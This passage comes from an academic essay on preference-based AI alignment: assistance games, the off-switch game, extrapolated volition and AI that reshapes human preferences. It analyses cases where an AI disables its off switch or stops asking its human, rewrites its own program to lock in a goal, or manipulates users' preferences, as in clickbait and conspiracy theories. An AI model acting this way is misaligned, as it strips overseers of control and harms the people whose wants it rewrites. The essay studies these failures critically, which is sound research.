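These cases involve informed and harmless wishes, so they leave open what to do about uninformed or harmful ones. Carlsmith rejects preference utilitarianism because enough sadists or paperclip maximizers could outvote everybody else, and he accepts some imposition on others as the lesser evil. Sen and Williams raise a different problem, which is that someone who lives under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to want freedom. Harsanyi can reply that fear has distorted her preferences, which works if she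 would want freedom once the fear lifted. But if, after a lifetime of oppression, she would still not want it, a helper must either accept that or rely on his own view of what she ought to want.

### Assistance games

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the idea into a proposal for designing AI based on three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine would treat King Midas's wish as evidence of what he wanted, and his horror when his food turned to gold as better evidence.

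Russell and three colleagues gave the mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns them. In the inverse problem, it observes behaviour and infers which rewards the behaviour is meant to earn. The cooperative version, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, and the players take actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$. Both receive the same reward $r$, and both try to maximize its expected total,

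$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The parameter $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences, and only the human can observe it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does.

Since the robot is watching, the human has a reason to act in ways that show what she wants. A cook who wants help with a salad might slice one tomato first, just to show the robot what she is making. The robot can then assume that she chose the tomato for that purpose. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), in the best pairs of strategies for these games, the human teaches in this way and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

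### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. The robot in their model can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

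Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell's book. Alice has an AI assistant called Rob, which is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. On Rob's evidence, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once therefore has an expected value of +10, the midpoint of the range, and switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve whenever the booking is worth more than 0 to her. The probability of this is 0.6, and the average value in those cases is +30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. The expected value of asking is

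$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18.$$

Asking beats booking by 8 because it prevents the bookings that Alice would have regretted, which make up 40% of cases and would cost her 20 on average. In general, if an action is worth $U$ to the human, the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its switch. If Alice presses the switch, the robot learns that its plan was bad for her, but it would learn nothing about the plan if lightning cut its power.

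### When the robot stops asking

The formula assumes that Alice always answers correctly. If she tossed a coin instead, asking would be worth half of 10, and Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For more competent people, they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so that the human allows an action worth $U$ with probability

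$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If $\beta$ is 10, she wrongly allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. Whether the robot still defers depends on how its uncertainty compares with her unreliability.

It may take very few mistakes to stop it. In Neth's second example, Rob has good reason to think that Alice will like the hotel, and the possible values run from −10 to +90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that her answer misleads Rob with probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps because it mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

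$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the original example gives a much higher threshold.

| Possible values of the booking | Book at once | Ask, with reliable answers | Rob stops asking if answers mislead it more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
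| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

Ignoring Alice isn't always wrong, because if Rob's confidence is justified, her refusal may well be a slip of the tongue. But the outcome now depends on Rob's initial beliefs about her. Russell's design was supposed to spare developers from having to specify Alice's preferences correctly, but Neth argues that specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. The stakes can also be higher than a hotel bill. Rob might be confident in a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

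Developers also can't simply make Rob very uncertain about Alice's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, study Alice and then decide for itself. Once it had learned her preferences exactly, it would gain nothing by asking her, and any chance that she would make a mistake would be a reason not to ask.

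Neth also questions the theorem's assumptions about the robot, which must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse even free information, because information can mislead. Exact revision is also too hard to compute in general, so a real robot could at best approximate it and would have to allow for its own errors.

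Later models relax some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the original patterns typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human's rationality is limited. These results suggest that uncertainty is necessary for deference, but Neth's hotel example shows that it isn't sufficient.

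A machine that always defers to people may still not benefit them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. For example, Wiener's bottle factory could have had an off switch that always worked and still bankrupted its owner, if the owner never thought to use it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. In an assistance game, Rob can be uncertain about which utility function Alice has, but the game assumes that she has one. If she has no settled ranking of the pyramids and the giant panda, Rob is looking for something that doesn't exist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore drops the assumption that the human can compare every pair of actions. This describes most people better, but when Alice has no preference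 between two plans, Rob can't use her preferences to choose between them.

### Larger games and more people

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, such as collecting lemons on a small grid, with around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to a world like the video game *Minecraft*, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for a robot to check one by one.

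Most large games still cannot be solved exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes full planning as too slow to do while the robot is working, and gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so the algorithms may do better on typical tasks.

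Serving several people creates a problem that Alice and Rob don't have. If a robot maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs, each person gains by appearing to care more than she does, and people who merely tell the robot what they want can exaggerate without giving anything up. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a game in which people first choose among several options for themselves, and the robot then uses those choices to decide what to do for the group. Someone who wants to mislead the robot must choose options she likes less, which reduces her incentive to pretend.

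### Coherent extrapolated volition

A machine could learn Alice's present preferences perfectly and still serve her badly, because she may be wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

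This correction is so small that we hardly notice making it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know what he would want a superintelligent machine to do. He would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might have rejected many of his present beliefs. Some of his wishes apply already, though. He doesn't know what paperclips are, but he wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

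Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and "were more the people we wished we were". The last condition matters for someone like Fred, who hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Fred might still want Steve dead if he knew more, but the man he hopes to become would be horrified by the idea.

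The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere". Agreement isn't a simple majority vote, since a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky lists three reasons for caution about an extrapolation:

- Spread: the person could turn out in many different ways, so the result is unpredictable.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain both if he got a banana and if he didn't.
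- Distance: the present person would find the result hard to understand or accept.

He wanted the machine to require much stronger evidence for "do this" than for "don't do that". If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying what we have. If the wishes were too chaotic, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

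This approach specifies values by reference to what people would want. The programmers would not write down a morality, and Yudkowsky thought they deserved no larger say than anyone else. They also would not fix today's morality in place, because people once regarded slavery as normal and some of our own habits may look as bad to our descendants. The extrapolation should predict such regrets. It could even show that people don't want a machine to extrapolate their wishes at all, in which case the machine would replace itself or shut down.

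But the programmers still have to define the extrapolation, and different definitions may give different answers. Suppose a young woman is torn between joining a convent and studying philosophy. She may end up devout if we imagine her spending ten years in the convent before she meets the philosophers, and an atheist if we reverse the order. She learns the same facts and hears the same arguments either way, and each older self may be glad of how she turned out.

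Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each of which approves of itself, though he wrote that they might also all converge on much the same result. He suggested that the machine could survey the possibilities and see whether one was obviously best. This would help if the possible future selves mostly agreed, but otherwise the machine would need a standard for choosing among them, which is the circularity that Carlsmith worries about. Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out how much people would converge.

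### What behaviour cannot reveal

Russell's robot and Yudkowsky's extrapolation both need to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

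$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a model of how a person turns wants into actions) maps that reward function to that behaviour. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. An observer can therefore attribute any wants to a person by assuming whatever irrationality would make them fit her behaviour.

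In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Her decision to call has several possible explanations.

| What Alice wants | How she decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | She works out from the cards that she is probably ahead | Calls |
| To flatter Bob by losing to him | She infers from his confidence that she is probably behind | Calls |
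| To lose money | She works out that she is probably ahead, and always does the worst thing for her own aims | Calls |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed set of habits | Calls |

More evidence can help test the flattery explanation. If Alice knew Bob's cards and still played to win, we would normally conclude that she wanted the money. But the last two explanations can predict the same play as the money explanation in every hand. If Alice wants to lose but always chooses badly, she behaves exactly as she would if she wanted to win and chose well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

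A robot could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and found that this preference doesn't single out the sensible explanation. If a program describes what Alice wants and how she plans, a few extra symbols are enough to reverse both. The explanation by habit is also about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation must at least reproduce her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

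One reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. We could describe the history of the universe by a single "law" that lists every event in order, but physicists still find short laws that work. Wants and planning may be the shortest explanation of what people do. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead us to them, and the conjecture would be false. The arguments for the conjecture don't rule this out, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest available.

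But this reply doesn't remove the reversed explanation, which remains about equally simple. The comparison with physics is also limited, because either explanation will do for predicting Alice's next move, but a robot meant to help her has to know whether to help her win or lose. A developer could rule out the reversed explanation by assumption, but others would remain, such as one that treats half of Alice's choices as habits and the other half as desires.

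We could also look inside Alice's head. If she were a computer program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was high, we would conclude that she wanted money. If the program judged her chances from Bob's manner and called when they were low, we would conclude that she wanted Bob. This requires us to know what the parts of the program represent, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

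People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. For example, people will pay more for a box of chocolates after thinking of an unrelated high number. Most of us would call this a mistake, but we wouldn't say the same about paying more for chocolates that taste better. A developer could build such assumptions into a machine, and a few might be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

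People disagree about harder cases. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that serves such a person's "true" preferences must treat one of her answers as the mistake, but her view of which one it is may depend on when the machine asks her.

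## Satisfying preferences by changing the people who hold them

Slovic and Tversky used an argument to change some people's minds about Allais's gambles. A machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences could do the same, and it would have a reason to pick whichever argument leaves people easiest to satisfy. In 2007, DanielLC, a member of a utilitarian web forum, raised the general question: if the aim is for people's preferences and the universe to match, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?"

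### Whose preferences go into the sum

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, turned this into a question about what utility function to give a superintelligent AI. Dai considers three. Each scores a possible history of the world, $w$, by adding up people's utilities for it, but they include different people:

- The outcome rule, $U(w)$, counts everyone who exists in that history.
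- The present rule, $U'(w)$, counts everyone who exists when the AI makes its decision.
- The frozen rule, $U''(w)$, counts everyone who existed on one fixed date, $T_0$, however long ago that was.

Suppose only two people exist, and each rates the present world at 40 out of 100. An AI could improve the world until each rates it at 70. Or it could leave the world alone and alter the two people until they rate it at 100, although these altered lives are worth only 10 by their original preferences.

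| | Total by original preferences | Total by the preferences people end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Improve the world | 70 + 70 = 140 | 70 + 70 = 140 |
| Alter the people | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

The outcome rule favors altering people. It uses the right-hand column because the altered people are the ones who live in that history. It would rate a history in which contented newcomers replace the original people just as highly. The present rule and the frozen rule both use the left-hand column, so they favor improving the world.

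A defender of the outcome rule could point out that the two people hold their original preferences until they are altered. Suppose we weight each set of preferences by how long they hold it. If each person spends a fraction $f$ of the remaining time altered, alteration scores $10(1-f) + 100f$ per person, which is more than 70 when $f$ is greater than two thirds. If they have thirty years left, the AI meets this condition by altering them within the first ten.

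The present rule has a different fault, which is that it can give an AI a reason to abandon it. Suppose that over thirty years, without any interference, our two people come to want a quieter life. An AI that follows the present rule will then rebuild the world to suit them, and the result will be worth only 50 to each of them by today's preferences. The AI can foresee this, and today it counts only today's preferences. It therefore compares a total of 100 for leaving its program alone with 140 for rewriting the program to serve today's preferences forever, and it rewrites the program to follow the frozen rule.

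Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the post, objected that only a badly programmed AI would do this, since a rule that follows people's preferences as they change and a rule that sticks to today's preferences are different functions. Whether he is right depends on what the first rule requires. If the AI must arrange the whole future as today's people would like, rewriting the program is a good way to do that. If it must give people at every date what they want at that date, rewriting the program would be a mistake, but altering people would again be a good plan.

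The frozen rule is consistent, but it lets whoever was alive on an arbitrary date shape everything that happens afterwards, and Dai doubts that many utilitarians would accept that. Our two people might rate the world built for their younger selves at 30, when an AI that followed their changing preferences could have given them 70. Some commenters were content with the frozen rule. They argued that people alive today care about their future selves and their descendants, and may want them to have whatever they turn out to want. This argument holds only to the extent that people on the chosen date are that generous, and it would have given slaves little reassurance if $T_0$ had fallen in a century of slave-owners.

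An AI could also freeze people's preferences without anybody choosing a date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people with personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a slightly outdated picture of its user's values and draws her back towards it, while she tries to adapt to circumstances that drift at a constant speed $v$. If the assistant pulls with strength $\alpha$ and updates its picture at rate $\lambda$, and she adapts at rate $w$, her values end up trailing behind her circumstances by

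$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the model's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), she trails by 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant never updated its picture, the gap would grow as long as circumstances kept changing. She also has little reason to stop using it, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

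The model assumes that every set of circumstances has a best set of values, so it always counts it as a loss when people's values lag behind their circumstances. It would therefore also count someone who refused to adjust to life under a dictator as maladapted, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

### The wish to stay as one is

Most people would hate for an AI to adjust their preferences, and that is itself a preference. One commenter on Dai's post concluded that an AI can't adjust people's preferences to match the world if those people prefer not to be adjusted.

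Under the outcome rule, this wish doesn't protect them, because the AI can remove it along with everything else. Once altered, the pair don't object to what happened to them. We could still count the old objection by deducting points for each altered person, but alteration would then score 100 minus the deduction, so a deduction of less than 30 wouldn't protect anyone.

The philosopher Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes how to remove a person's objection to having their preferences changed without violating that objection. Suppose Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. The method starts with her highest-order preference, which is her wish that nobody interfere. Once that wish is gone, changing the ambition violates none of her remaining preferences. Ann might have a preference that protects itself,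 a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. Removing it would violate it, but satisfying all her other preferences could outweigh that one violation.

Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even and the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she passionately wants both to be true. Everyone connected to the machine is as satisfied as anyone can be, so under a theory that counts only satisfaction, we are obliged to connect ourselves and everyone else.

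Parfit had described a smaller version of the machine. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another injection, and then supplies you with the drug for life. You satisfy a very strong desire every day, but your life doesn't seem any better. Parfit argued that people have global preferences, which concern how their lives go as a whole, and that you would prefer a life without the addiction even if you could always get the drug. This explains well what is wrong with the drug, but an AI that can add a craving can presumably change global preferences too.

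People's wish not to be changed therefore protects them only under a rule that judges the future by their current preferences. Under that rule, it can decide a close case. Suppose the altered lives were worth 75 by our two people's original preferences, minus 10 because the people had been altered. That leaves 65, so the AI would choose to improve the world instead, which is worth 70.

### Electrodes and sour grapes

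Wireheading does not change people's preferences, so a novelist with an electrode in her brain may feel as though she has finished her book while her preference for finishing it remains unsatisfied. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives other cases where what people prefer differs from what would make them happiest, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences. Preference theories can therefore explain what is wrong with Bostrom's loop of recorded bliss. But that explanation no longer applies if an AI makes the novelist want the electrode, or want her book to stay unwritten.

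Drugs already change people's preferences. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that a heroin addict really does prefer heroin to a normal life while the addiction lasts. She expected people who could edit their own preferences to slide gradually towards wireheading. Another commenter expected the opposite. He saw many more books on dieting and saving money than on learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor, which suggests that people would rather strengthen their long-term preferences than give in to short-term ones. His evidence covers only changes that people choose for themselves, so it is no reason to expect the same from an AI that chooses for them.

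Ordinary hardship can also change what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after this story and called the result an adaptive preference. He distinguished it from character planning, in which a person sets out to want what she can have. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and he would presumably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

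Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring welfare by satisfied desires. People who have been poor or downtrodden all their lives often learn to want little, because hoping for more only hurts. By that measure, they can seem to be doing well. Martha Nussbaum described women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but saw nothing wrong with their situation. After a government programme told them about other ways of living, they became much more discontented and began demanding clean water from the local authorities.

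These cases cause trouble for all of Dai's rules. Under the outcome rule, the government programme counts as a harm unless the water arrives, and a cheaper programme that taught the women to be even more content would score higher. If the AI decides before the programme begins, then under the present rule and the frozen rule it judges the future by preferences that deprivation has already shaped. Idealized preferences help only if the people concerned would change their minds on learning more, as these women did. The same is true in Sen and Williams's example of people too frightened to want freedom.

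Adapting can be good for a person. A dancer who takes up the guitar after an injury ends her career has also come to want what she can get. Most of us would be glad for her and want a helper to encourage the change.

### Counting only changes to the world

An AI could still try to tell the two kinds of satisfaction apart and count only what it achieves by changing the world. Zinke calls the strict version of this idea radical world-directed utilitarianism. On this view, the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences people actually have, so making them want something else does not make an act better.

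She thinks this is too strict. Ann, the would-be pop star, has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents could encourage her interest in painting, or introduce her to punk. In another case, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to take it together, but one wants the sea and the other wants the mountains. They can't both be satisfied unless a preference changes. As a compromise, Zinke suggests satisfying the preferences people have and changing them only when that is impossible.

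She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the compromise, though. If satisfaction is all that matters, it shouldn't matter which preferences came first. A justification would have to appeal to something else, such as people's autonomy. This is a serious problem for anyone who values satisfied preferences for their own sake. It is less serious for Harsanyi, because his principle of preference autonomy requires an AI to consult Ann, and an AI that rewrites her preferences has ignored her.

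Stuart Armstrong, who later helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal people's preferences, proposed a "simple hack" in the comments on Dai's post. An AI's decision can change both how satisfied people are by their current standards and the standards themselves. Armstrong's AI would consider only the first effect. When deciding whether to industrialize a tribe, it would use the tribe's current preferences, and if it went ahead, it would use their new ones from then on. Another commenter asked what would stop this AI from rewriting itself to keep using the current preferences for good. The hack amounts to the present rule and has the same fault, and Armstrong conceded that it did not work as he had hoped.

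Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a more careful version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. People's preferences are a main example. During training, the AI scores each action by the reward that action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would by default. If an AI trained this way altered our two people, it would score the result as though they were unaltered, and get 10 for each person.

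In one illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path would bring 10, but somebody is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The new agent calculates what the short path would be worth with the person still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an AI of this kind would have no reason to make people easier to please, but it would take advantage if they became so.

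The method also doesn't prevent influence that occurs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method keeps people safe only if their preferences are fairly robust to unintended influence, which nobody has shown.

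### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the whole problem into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A reward function normally scores each action $a$ that takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. In their version, the score

$$R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

also depends on $\theta$, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, so the same action may get different scores from the same person at different times. If no way of behaving is best by the standards of every $\theta$ she could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the mathematics doesn't determine what the AI should do.

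For example, suppose an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob gives the first theory a score of −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. If the AI adds up the scores as Bob gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that adds up scores this way, and plans far enough ahead, will make an irreversible change to a person if the change leads to a higher long-run average score than anything possible without it.

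Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets a recommendation system a good score immediately, and the harm comes later, when users stop trusting its recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will therefore always choose clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might have in such cases.

| Objective | Which preferences judge the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
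|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before the AI influenced her |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Locks them in, even if she later changes her mind for good reasons |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
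| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

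They find that recommendation systems come closest to using real-time reward, and that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward. Initial reward is close to the frozen rule, but it doesn't prevent the AI from changing people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one and dislike the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write poetry and keep him at it, even though he scores every day of his new life at −10.

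ParetoUD was Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the AI's behaviour is no worse than doing nothing by any set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among the options that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve by some of those preferences without making it worse by others. This requirement would stop the AI from helping our two people at all, because even preferences they will never actually hold can rule out an option. If the AI could make them want the world exactly as it is, then doing nothing already scores 100 by those possible preferences, and any improvement would score lower.

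One could exclude such preferences as illegitimate, but one can't identify them from the mathematics alone. Suppose Bob is afraid of water and the AI can take him swimming. He would hate the first lesson and love all the later ones. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example, but most people would want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective can depend on facts about the case that the formal description leaves out.

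The same uncertainty arises in data from real people even when no AI is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines moral preferences that shifted over several sessions. Some participants gradually based their answers on fewer features of each case. They may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case an AI should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones.

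### Making the change itself the target

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is a mistake to look for the one set of preferences that an AI should satisfy. They argue that people partly construct their preferences as they go along, so there may be no finished set for the AI to find or leave untouched. For instance, more people favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes it by the chance of survival than when she describes it by the chance of death, although the probabilities are identical. An AI that asks about the treatment has to put it one way or the other. If influence is unavoidable, it makes sense to regulate it, and Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should promote a person's well-being within five constraints on how it may change her:

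- Inner coherence: it should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals, her identity and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: the preferences she has at the end should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
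- Empowerment: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The alteration of our two people would satisfy most of this list. Afterwards they have no inner conflicts and approve of everything that happened, and they need not believe anything false. Empowerment matters mainly when the AI is unsure of people's preferences, and it can be quite sure of preferences that it has just installed. Bounded influence therefore has to do nearly all the work. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, the constraint is

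$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step,}$$

where $B$ is a total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at any one time. This would rule out altering the two people if the limits were tight enough. But the sum counts the distance again at every step, so small lasting changes become expensive. If an AI introduces someone to opera and this moves her preferences by one unit for good, it has used 365 units of the budget after a year of daily steps, however much she enjoys the opera.

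Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a sketch and leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They also admit that how people would have turned out without intervention is a poor baseline when that path already includes discrimination or addiction. Nussbaum's villagers are an example. The government programme changed their preferences a lot in a short time, and a strict limit on influence would have blocked it. To make an exception, the designers would have to decide beforehand that wanting clean water was an improvement.

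## Whose preferences count, and what follows if all of them do

An AI that serves everybody's preferences impartially has to decide who counts as "everybody". Nussbaum's villagers clearly have preferences, even if it is hard to say which ones an AI should serve. Paperclip maximizers also seem to have preferences, and in some sense so do thermostats. Some existing beings want others to suffer. Most of the beings who will ever have preferences don't exist yet, and the AI's choices may determine which of them ever will.

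### Factories and thermostats

Carlsmith imagines two versions of Clippy. The first is conscious and cares passionately about paperclips, and he would happily make her a few even if she never found out. The second is a mobile factory with clever software and no feelings, which turns raw material into paperclips just as reliably. He quickly loses sympathy for this one. Yet both versions rank outcomes in the same way, so if satisfying preferences is what matters, it is hard to see why the factory's preferences should count for less.

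We could say that a preference matters only if somebody has feelings about it. That is plausible, but it makes what matters depend partly on consciousness, when preferences were supposed to settle it. We could instead count anything whose behaviour we can predict by assuming it has a goal, as we do when we assume that a chess program wants to win. But that includes very simple things. A thermostat set to 22.5 °C behaves as if it wanted the room at that temperature, so opening a window would frustrate its preference. niplav (2023) points out that if we go by behaviour alone, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium has apparently satisfied them. Evolution also looks a bit like an agent that wants more DNA, but few people feel obliged to spend resources on storing large amounts of it.

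Brian Tomasik, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is willing to give the thermostat a little weight because he sees animals as very complicated thermostats. The weight is so small that he would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. But small weights add up across enough systems. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. If each molecule counted for a millionth of a billionth as much as a mouse, the gram would count for as much as thirty million mice. Tomasik replies that even a thermostat is far more complex than a chemical bond and that complexity may add moral weight, though it would have to add a great deal to offset such large numbers.

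### A definition that covers every pattern

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to replace these judgements with a definition. Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's, start from a list of people and their utility functions, but the physical world doesn't come with such a list. Oesterheld therefore works with cellular automata, model universes made of cells that are each in one of a few states and change according to a fixed rule. He calls any pattern on a finite set of cells a structure and asks what each structure would want if it wanted anything.

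He imagines that someone chose the structure in order to maximize a utility function $u$, and uses Bayes' theorem to find how probable each $u$ is:

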